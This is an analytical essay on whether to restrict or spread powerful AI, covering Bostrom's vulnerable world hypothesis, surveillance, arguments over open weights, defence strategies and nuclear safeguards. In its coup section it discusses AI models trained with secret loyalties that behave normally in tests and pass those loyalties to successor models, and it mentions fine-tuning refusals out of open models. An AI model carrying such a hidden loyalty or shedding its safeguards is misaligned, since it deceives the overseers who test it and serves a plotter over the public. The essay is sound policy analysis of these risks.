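To show what highly effective policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the video and sound live, including what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which would include most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the ways people could use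 such a system.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price he thinks might soon be within reach as cameras, data storage and computing get cheaper, not an estimate of what the system would cost to build and run. He adds that at this price the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

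Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the panopticon after somebody draws a black ball. That would take many years, while a blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction at any time, and governments might then have only days or hours to respond. So he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

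He also lists much milder measures. Governments could require background checks for workers in certain laboratories, license amateur biologists, track dangerous materials, and make biotech suppliers identify their customers. Instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, they could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. The sceptics at Suleyman's seminar had something like this in mind when they suggested securing the hardware. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with such measures, but warns that they protect against only some black balls and perhaps only for a while.

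### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He says they should weigh it against other reasons, and doesn't claim that governments should build the panopticon. He says almost nothing about the other reasons because he thinks they are already well known.

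Many readers have nevertheless taken the paper as an endorsement of mass surveillance, partly because Bostrom writes in a summary on the first page that to have a general capacity to deal with the easy-nukes type of invention, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". But he is describing a general capacity. A society probably does need to watch everybody to protect itself against every possible black ball, including ones made from glass and batteries, but if it is worried about a particular pathogen, it may only need to watch the people who could make it.

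### A toy calculation

How much difference this makes is easier to see in a toy example with made-up numbers. Suppose one person in 100 million is willing to devastate civilization and would try once a decade. Out of 8 billion people, that is 80 people, who would together make 8 attempts a year if they all had the means. Suppose also that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it, and that the goal is to keep the chance of a success below 1% a year.

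| Share of willing people who have the means | Attempts per year | Yearly chance of a success with no policing | Share of attempts the police must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | over 99.9% | about 99.87% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.8 | about 55% | about 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | about 8% | about 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 | about 0.8% | none |

The case for the panopticon is that if everyone has the means, the police can miss only about one attempt in 800, and they don't know which of 8 billion people to watch. If only one person in 1,000 has the means, and willing people are no more likely to have them than anyone else, the world meets the target without policing. In this example, restricting access makes it unnecessary to watch everybody. A risk of 1% a year should still seem too high, since it adds up over the decades, but the police could reduce it by watching only the 8 million people who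 have access.

The weak point is the assumption that willing people are no more likely than others to have access. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. If people like this train as biologists or apply for jobs in the right laboratories, one in 100 or even one in 10 of them might have the means, compared with one in 1,000 of the general population. The restrictions would still help, but much less.

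The result also depends on how many people are willing to destroy a city, which nobody knows. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it if it were easy. At that rate there would be 800 attempts a year instead of 8, and governments would have to limit access to the means to about one person in 100,000 to achieve the same safety.

The first horn of Suleyman's dilemma is the worry that the world will move up this table. A closed model whose developer checks its customers keeps a dangerous capability in fewer hands. Open weights would put the world in the top row if they gave everyone the same capability and nothing else an attacker needed were scarce. The second condition matters as much as the first, because an attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, and their scarcity helps keep the world out of the top row.

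### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal. He notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do increasing damage with guns, bombs, germs and computers, but says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or even 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

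This is a good objection to anyone who claims that the danger is already growing, but it is weaker against Bostrom, since a black ball could come without a trend leading up to it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fires would hardly ever start there, and its inhabitants might never have seen one, so a chart of past fire damage would show a flat line at zero. But if they learned enough chemistry, any of them could start a magnesium fire hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which would release oxygen and let the fire spread across the planet.

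Nielsen's planet shows that a black ball is possible, but not that our urn contains one. He treats that question as open and coins the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rough opposite of Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, civilization is extremely unlikely to find a near-certain means of destroying itself, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Hanson's objection therefore weakens Suleyman's argument more than Bostrom's, because Suleyman predicts that cheap AI and synthetic biology will steadily give small groups more destructive power, a trend that should show up in data.

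### Collapse without a villain

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball. New technologies tend to depend on older ones, and companies tend to choose efficiency over spare capacity. If a system needs all of its parts, and the parts fail independently with probabilities *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). With 50 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, this is about 40%.

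The parts often aren't independent, which can make things worse. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, such dependence will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

Manheim lists several conditions for growing fragility, and some are doubtful. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, and failures must be hard to foresee and spread from one system to another. He concedes that computer networks are fairly robust because engineers designed them to be, so growing fragility is apparently not inevitable. He also presents his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's and agrees that restricting technology and strengthening global governance could help.

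But he thinks preventive policing would do nothing about this kind of risk, because there is nobody to arrest. It could even add to the danger, because if only a panopticon kept the apocalyptic residual from making an easy bomb, a very complicated system would have to work without a single failure.

### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom assumes that some fraction of people will always want to cause destruction, and says little about who they are. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this group isn't fixed. He argues that people join it because of what happens to them, and thinks totalitarianism is an important cause. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution.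 If Ćirković is right, a surveillance state could produce more of the people it was supposed to stop.

A novel is weak evidence, but it is plausible that repression radicalizes people. Bostrom could reply with his estimate that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same logic, a surveillance state that doubled the residual would increase the risk by only about as much. But this reply works only while nobody knows what the technology is. Once people know how dangerous a technology is and have restricted access to it, as in the lower rows of the table, doubling the number of people willing to misuse it roughly doubles the risk, and Ćirković's point becomes serious.

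Ćirković also criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as a lottery. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers could find the dangerous ones in advance, and he expects AI to help with this. But a good map would also be very useful to anyone who wanted a dangerous technology. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by revealing dangerous information, so somebody would have to restrict access to the map as well.

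### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

The most serious objection is that a system strong enough to stop every attacker could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts this. He says surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and that a bad world government might never fall. He also observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its citizens.

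Bostrom offers two replies. The first is that designers could split control of the system among several independent parties, who would all have to agree before it would run, and have it release only the information needed for a particular decision. (Nielsen is interested in something similar, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance".) Bostrom admits that this technical reply needs more work. The second is that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a much worse one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. This depends on the project still being run carefully after its founders have gone, and on a government in a crisis leaving its safeguards alone.

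Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that reasoning from extreme, unlikely scenarios will go wrong in the same way. He thinks anyone who imagines extreme disasters from too little governance should put equal effort into imagining extreme disasters from too much, and Bostrom's paper deals almost entirely with the former. Hanson isn't opposed to governance, and wants improving it to be a priority. But his criticism seems fair, because the panopticon brings its main benefit only if the hypothesis is true, whereas the danger of tyranny exists either way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, and that the panopticon would then certainly prevent devastation. It would still do more harm than good if it had more than a 10% chance of leading to something equally bad.

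### Where Bostrom and Suleyman differ

Bostrom and Suleyman both fear that a few people could gain the power to kill enormous numbers. Both think that halting technology altogether would be disastrous, but would accept targeted restrictions. Both also reason from outcomes that may be unlikely. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that each disaster they describe may have a small likelihood, but that even a slim chance demands urgent attention. They are less precise than Bostrom about what counts as a catastrophe. The billion deaths that alarmed Suleyman at his seminar would be about 12.5% of humanity, slightly below Bostrom's threshold, though the economic damage might well push such an event over it.

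Suleyman and Bostrom disagree mainly about surveillance. Suleyman sees it as one of the two disasters to avoid, while Bostrom sees it as a dangerous remedy that might be worth the danger. Suleyman also forecasts that humanity is heading for catastrophe or dystopia, whereas Bostrom makes a conditional claim and leaves the probability open. Suleyman thinks humanity must walk the narrow path forever, but Bostrom thinks a world with good enough policing and governance could safely keep inventing things, even if the urn is full of black balls.

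Bostrom supplies part of what Suleyman's argument lacks. He gives good reasons to think that if nuclear weapons could be made easily from common materials, secrecy, deterrence and control of materials would all fail, and only very intensive surveillance could work. Suleyman's argument depends on the same being true of AI, which isn't clear.

The danger Bostrom sees in AI is mostly of the safe-first-strike type. He lists it among the technologies that states might have strong incentives to use destructively. He notes that AI, along with better sensors and drones, is already making some countries' nuclear forces easier to destroy. He also worries that developers racing to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing their lead to somebody more reckless. Freedom tags on the general public would not address any of these dangers, because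 the actors to watch would be a few governments and companies.

AI could create an easy-nukes vulnerability if it gave untrained people enough uplift, meaning ability beyond what their other tools provide, to make something like the pathogen in Bostrom's five-person example. Open weights matter most in this case, and Suleyman's dilemma is at its sharpest. Two other types are also conceivable. Millions of businesses could each hand slightly too much control to AI systems because their competitors were doing so, which would resemble the "worse global warming" type. A developer could also release a system that had passed every reasonable safety test but was in fact dangerous, which would fit the "surprising strangelets" type. Bostrom reserves that type for bad luck, however, so if the developer had ignored warnings because a rival was close behind, the case would belong with the "safe first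 strike" type.

In a note, Bostrom also considers a vulnerability that AI policing could create. He imagines a centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, in an economy where robots had replaced human workers. Rulers could then kill large numbers of their own people without the risk of revolt and economic ruin that rulers face today. He adds that in many such scenarios they would also have less reason to kill anyone, since the police would keep them in power anyway and wealth would be plentiful.

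## Arguments against restricting access

The AI police force that Bostrom imagines is close to what many opponents of restriction fear most. They think keeping powerful AI in a few hands is more dangerous than letting it spread. Others expect restrictions to fail sooner or later, and want governments to concentrate on defences that still work once everyone has the technology.

### How totalitarian rule could become permanent

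The economist Bryan Caplan described the worst case in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous soon after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such governments are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

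Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that totalitarian rule did not last longer in Germany, the Soviet Union and China. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, while Stalin and Mao ruled securely until their deaths, even while millions of their people starved. Their systems softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. Caplan attributes much of this to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and Caplan expects its rivals to overwhelm it eventually.

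A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the most dangerous political development. He admits that he has few cases to draw on, since the Soviet bloc collapsed together and effectively counts as one.

Caplan thinks better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not help it last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep a country in fear. The real threat came from sceptics inside the party, who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He therefore worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen such people out, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI could plausibly have similar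 effects. A system that read officials' messages for years might detect their doubts, and AI administrators that kept following a dead leader's instructions would make the choice of successor matter less.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, also with great uncertainty. In a 2008 blog post for Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

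Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. But someone who believed that the world was vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and that only a world government could save it, could accept Caplan's figures and still want one. Merging all countries into one would raise his estimate of the risk of permanent totalitarianism by 20 percentage points, and a yearly risk of about 0.02% from some other catastrophe adds up to roughly as much over 1,000 years. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. He mainly doubts that it is doomed, since many problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be better than the cure. He also suggests that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would change the comparison.

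Most plans to restrict AI stop well short of world government, but Caplan thinks one could develop from a narrower international body. He argues that an environmental agency with enough power to do its job worldwide would end up controlling much of its member countries' domestic policy. An agency that decided who could use large amounts of computing power might gain similar control as more of the economy came to depend on AI. This risk is a good reason to limit such an agency's powers, but a much weaker argument against rules that one country applies to a handful of companies.

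Caplan and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a country could conquer the world by making an AI breakthrough first. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop any country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. His argument depends on proliferation, because the leading country could keep its monopoly for longer if governments became good at guarding model weights and chips.

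### Howard on licences and the "Dislightenment"

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restriction could also go wrong without a world government. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, possibly enforced through licences. He had already written, with Lazar and Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it.

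Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer, a pen or an AI model, will never cause harm. To make a model safe, a regulator would have to stop people from using it directly and leave them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Staff at the company would still have the full model and could fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, which would widen their lead. Anyone who wanted power would then try to get the full model too. Rich organizations would train their own, which Howard estimated would cost around $100 million, and others would steal a copy or get one through bribery. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard calls the result the "Dislightenment", a reversal of the Enlightenment, which trusted ordinary people with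 education and the vote.

Howard also thinks that enforcement would require mass surveillance, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a large model together. He quotes the policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who thought that policing people's use of their own computers would be highly unacceptable, and replies that centralized control would not work without such policing. But he admits that so many volunteers would be difficult to organize, and they would also have trouble keeping the project secret. For the largest models, then, a government could probably monitor only data centres, at least until training became much cheaper.

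Howard claims both that weights are so easy to copy that control is pointless and that control would give a few organizations overwhelming power. These claims are in tension, because the more easily weights leak, the less exclusive that power is. He could answer that leaks would favour criminals and spies over everybody else. That is probably true, but it describes a world with many dangerous actors more than one dominated by a single actor.

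Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. People who caused harm with a model would be liable, hospitals and other sensitive users would face strict rules, and governments would secure the things an attacker needs. He says that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job but far less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Liability makes sense for a careless business, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Howard also argued that there was plenty of time, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043. After three more years of rapid progress, that estimate looks far too low.

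Others have since made similar arguments. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or adapt. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, criticizes Anthropic for changing a model's behaviour without telling users. Anthropic reversed the change, but Konwinski objects that it had assumed the decision was its to make. He co-founded Databricks, which has published open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in the debate, as Suleyman did on the other side.

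### How AI could make a coup easier

Howard says little about how a company or government would turn better AI into political control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar try to explain this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They start from the premise that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people to cooperate. The coup attempted by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI could remove the need for such cooperation in three ways.

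A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He might start for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign army. As the systems took over more of the work, he would need fewer people who might refuse an illegal order. Eventually he could ignore an election result or a court ruling, and the army and civil service would keep working for him.

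The systems could instead have secret loyalties. A senior person at an AI company, or a spy inside it, could train a model to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If the company uses that model to help build its successors, the loyalty may pass to them. Governments and armed forces could then adopt the models without knowing about it, and the plotter could activate it when enough models are in place.

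A small group could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else. If AI takes over the research at a leading company, its executives could put huge numbers of copies of the AI to work on planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons. Few employees would need to know, and outsiders might not realize how capable the systems had become. The group could also use its lead in AI to make a country's military systems secretly loyal to it.

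Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, so the argument depends on what future systems could do. The concern that AI could replace soldiers seems the strongest, because it requires only AI that can do their jobs and follow orders. A secret loyalty built into an AI system would have to survive testing and retraining, perhaps for years, and any plot that depends on exclusive access would have to succeed before competitors catch up.

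Open weights would help against only some of these risks. They directly reduce exclusive access, provided open models are nearly as good as closed ones. They also let outside researchers look for secret loyalties, though an army might use a different version from the published one. But open weights could help a ruler who wants obedient AI soldiers. The developer of a closed model can refuse to supply him or can train the model to reject illegal orders, but he could download an open model and fine-tune the refusals away.

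### Why open weights may not spread power

An open-weight model gives everyone the same file, but people still need chips to run it. A ministry that can run a million copies will get far more out of it than a newspaper that can run ten. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Computers later became small and personal, but the most capable AI keeps moving into larger data centres because it improves with more computing power, data and electricity. While that continues, publishing weights will spread power much less than Howard hopes. Published weights are better protection against a company or government that cuts off a service, as happened in June 2026, than against one that owns most of the chips.

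The small number of frontier developers also makes them easier to oversee. Davidson and colleagues want these developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to let independent experts audit the models for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several institutions. A legislature could then use AI as good as the president's to check what the president's AI was doing.

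A regulator that answers only to the president would do little to stop a president who was planning a coup, and would give him more control over AI. Konwinski's remark about AI companies, that "good intentions are not a governance system", also applies to their overseers. Courts, legislatures and rival companies would need to provide checks as well, and governments would have to set these up before anyone had a decisive lead. That would be difficult, but not obviously harder than catching every misuse of an open model. The risk of concentrated power alone therefore seems to make a moderate case for open weights, and a much stronger one in a country whose courts and legislature are already weak.

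### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

People who prefer building defences to restricting access usually start from the falling cost of AI. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips let each dollar buy more computing power ("compute"), and better training methods let each unit of compute achieve more. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a better model (the "performance effect"). The price of any given capability also falls, so more people can afford it (the "access effect").

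The performance effect favours the biggest spenders, who usually reach a new capability first. Others reach the same capability later, by which time the leaders have moved on. If a capability costs *C* to train at first and the cost halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it costs *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge thesis, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, which means halving roughly every six months. Suppose a capability costs $100 million when it first appears:

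| Budget | Wait if the cost halves every 6 months | Wait if it halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| $1 million | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| $10,000 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

Small groups would get the capability eventually in either case, but a society with 13 years to prepare is much better off than one with six. The table covers only people who train the model themselves. If anyone who has the capability publishes the weights, everyone else can get it immediately. Mallaby guesses that open Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months, which would make the wait shorter than any in the table.

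In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy on this delay. She distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Limits on chip sales can affect who trains the next frontier model, because that may take hundreds of thousands of chips. But a terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

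Toner therefore rejects permanent nonproliferation as both invasive and ineffective. She proposes building defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Governments can use more of this time to prepare if they forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. They can also delay wide availability, and Toner supports modest efforts to do so. She approves of developers keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Her disagreement with supporters of restriction is therefore partly about how long it should last.

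### Building defences instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner, arguing that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and also makes society more brittle. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone at once, and institutions that count on attackers not having AI may neglect other protections. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. For example, a model that writes an email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, since the text may look the same. Email filters and banks' payment checks have more information to use.

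Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI changing society slowly. They think businesses take decades to reorganize around a major technology, and that safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. But those delays mostly affect defenders. A hospital may have to test new software, train staff and find the money before it can switch, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change, defences could take longer to build than they suggest.

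Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes his philosophy as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that the defences should not put anyone in charge of everybody else. Cleaner indoor air meets that condition because it protects people from infection without recording who they are or where they go. Encryption and secure software also meet it, but a national camera network would not, even if it caught many attackers.

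According to 80,000 Hours, d/acc has inspired a programme for start-ups at the company incubator Entrepreneur First. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the idea may not last, because it relies on people continuing to build only the right things and to admire others who do. Incentives often shape culture, the reply argues, so a principle without financial incentives may not survive for generations. Defensive goods can protect many people who will never pay for them, as when a company cleans the air in a railway station. This suggests that governments would have to fund much of the work.

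Buterin also accepts that defence might not be ready in time. As a fallback, he proposes a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new authorization every week from several international bodies, which would have to authorize all the machines or none, so they could not favour a friendly company. Even a leading advocate of decentralization therefore wants a global off switch, though one much harder to abuse than a power to switch off chosen users.

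Restriction and defence can be combined. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities, and sort it into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these could mean making the attack harder to attempt, securing the control systems, and restoring electricity quickly, which is useful whether or not the attacker used AI.

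### Patching software and protecting people

Defence is most promising in software, where a company that has found a flaw can write one fix and send it to all its customers at almost no cost. A model that is good at finding flaws, like Anthropic's Mythos, can also find them for defenders. During the adaptation buffer, defenders can use such a model while most attackers can't, as long as its developer gives access to the people who maintain important software. Restricting access can hinder this work, because a small hospital or a volunteer programmer is less likely to be approved than a large bank.

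But writing a fix often takes less time than getting it installed. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack, and many victims had not installed it. AI could shorten the search for a flaw from weeks to hours and leave that delay almost unchanged. The delay is worse in factories and power stations, which may run old equipment that nobody can update without stopping work. The argument that open access helps defenders is therefore strong for phones that update themselves overnight but considerably weaker for water plants.

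Defense is much harder in biology than in software. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorized the first vaccines that December, but about half of the world's population was still not fully vaccinated at the end of 2021. Better AI could have saved little time on the design. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took most of the two years, while the virus kept spreading. A company can also update the software on a billion phones without asking each owner, but it can't vaccinate people that way.

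Biological defences therefore have to be in place before an attack, and preferably work against diseases nobody has identified yet. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, screening DNA orders and developing antivirals that work against many viruses, though she says she is not a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. She also thought AI companies' tests already gave a clear forecast of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so on her account the buffer for that capability had begun. That buffer could easily be too short. Stockpiling masks might take a year or two, and fitting better ventilation in most of the world's public buildings would surely take much longer than eight months.

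### When defence can win

For defence to succeed, enough people must have protection before attackers have the capability. An invention protects no one until it is installed, so the relevant time is how long installation takes. New capabilities also keep appearing. If one appears every year and each takes three years to defend against, a society has to run three large defence programmes at once. Toner admits that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't like the world's chances.

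Defence can work even when it costs more than attack, as long as the defender can outspend the attacker by enough. Suppose it takes $1,000 of defence to cancel out $1 of attack. A government that spends $10 billion could still hold off a terrorist group with $1 million, but not a hostile state with $100 million. When attack is cheaper than defence, a society can therefore be exposed to other governments but still safe from small groups, which are Suleyman's main concern.

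Finally, people have to survive the failures, which is much more likely with cyberattacks than with engineered pandemics.

If attack keeps a lasting advantage, the adaptation buffer only postpones the danger. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder considered a similar problem in another chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, about machines that could build weapons molecule by molecule. If defence is easy, they argue, many independent groups can coexist even when some are unreliable. If resisting a weapon is much harder than using one, there will be a strong temptation to keep power in very few hands, which would increase the risk of oppression. They wrongly thought such machines might arrive before 2020, which is a reason to be careful about declaring that attack has a lasting advantage, but their reasoning applies to any technology that is much easier to attack with than to defend against.

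If attackers had a lasting advantage, the case for restriction would be stronger, but restriction would also be more dangerous, because governments would have to maintain it indefinitely and keep tightening it as AI became cheaper. Before going that far, they could license the suppliers of the DNA and laboratory equipment that an attacker also needs. But if people with hardly any skill could one day use cheap machines to make a pathogen from common chemicals, there would be little left to license, and the choice would look much more like the one Bostrom described.

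## What nuclear, chemical and biological arms inspections show

Bostrom's easily made bomb is hypothetical, but governments have spent eighty years trying to control real weapons. International inspectors have counted plutonium in Japan and watched American contractors destroy nerve gas, which shows that intrusive control is possible without mass surveillance. It is harder to say how well such control has worked, and whether it worked for reasons that also apply to AI.

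### The failed plans of 1946

The first and most ambitious plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. A group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. They had considered leaving the plants under national control and having inspectors visit them, but decided this would not work. Most of the steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. If only the authority could do dangerous work, anyone else doing it would obviously be breaking the rules.

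The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. His version added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, with inspections to follow. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

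Stalin would probably have refused any plan that let foreigners tour his factories, so a better proposal might have made no difference. But the two sides also disagreed about who should go first. By disarming first, the Americans would have lost their nuclear monopoly before inspections began. Allowing inspections first would have revealed Soviet factories while the Americans still had bombs. Two countries with rival AI programmes could easily deadlock over the same question.

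### How nuclear safeguards work

Governments eventually accepted a much weaker arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them. Nearly all other states promised never to get any and to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the resulting safeguards system works.

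A state first declares its nuclear facilities, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and sends the agency their floor plans. Inspectors check the plans against the building, both during construction and afterwards. The plant's operator keeps accounts of all nuclear material, rather as a bank does with money, and for each part of the plant inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

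The answer is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors want to know whether the gap is big enough to hide enough material for a bomb, so they measure it in "significant quantities", the agency's estimates of how much material one weapon takes. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enriching uranium means raising its share. Baker notes that critics think a bomb could take between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

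Accounting alone is not enough at a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error. So inspectors also seal containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and keep cameras running in storerooms. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded no movement, the last count is still valid. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

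Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each holding a kilogram of plutonium, and the government secretly removes 8 kilograms. If it empties 8 cans, inspectors need to check about 250 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If it takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 cans, they need to check fewer than 30, but their instruments must be precise enough to detect that a tenth is missing. Inspectors therefore check many cans roughly and a few very carefully. They return every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the type of material stored there into a weapon.

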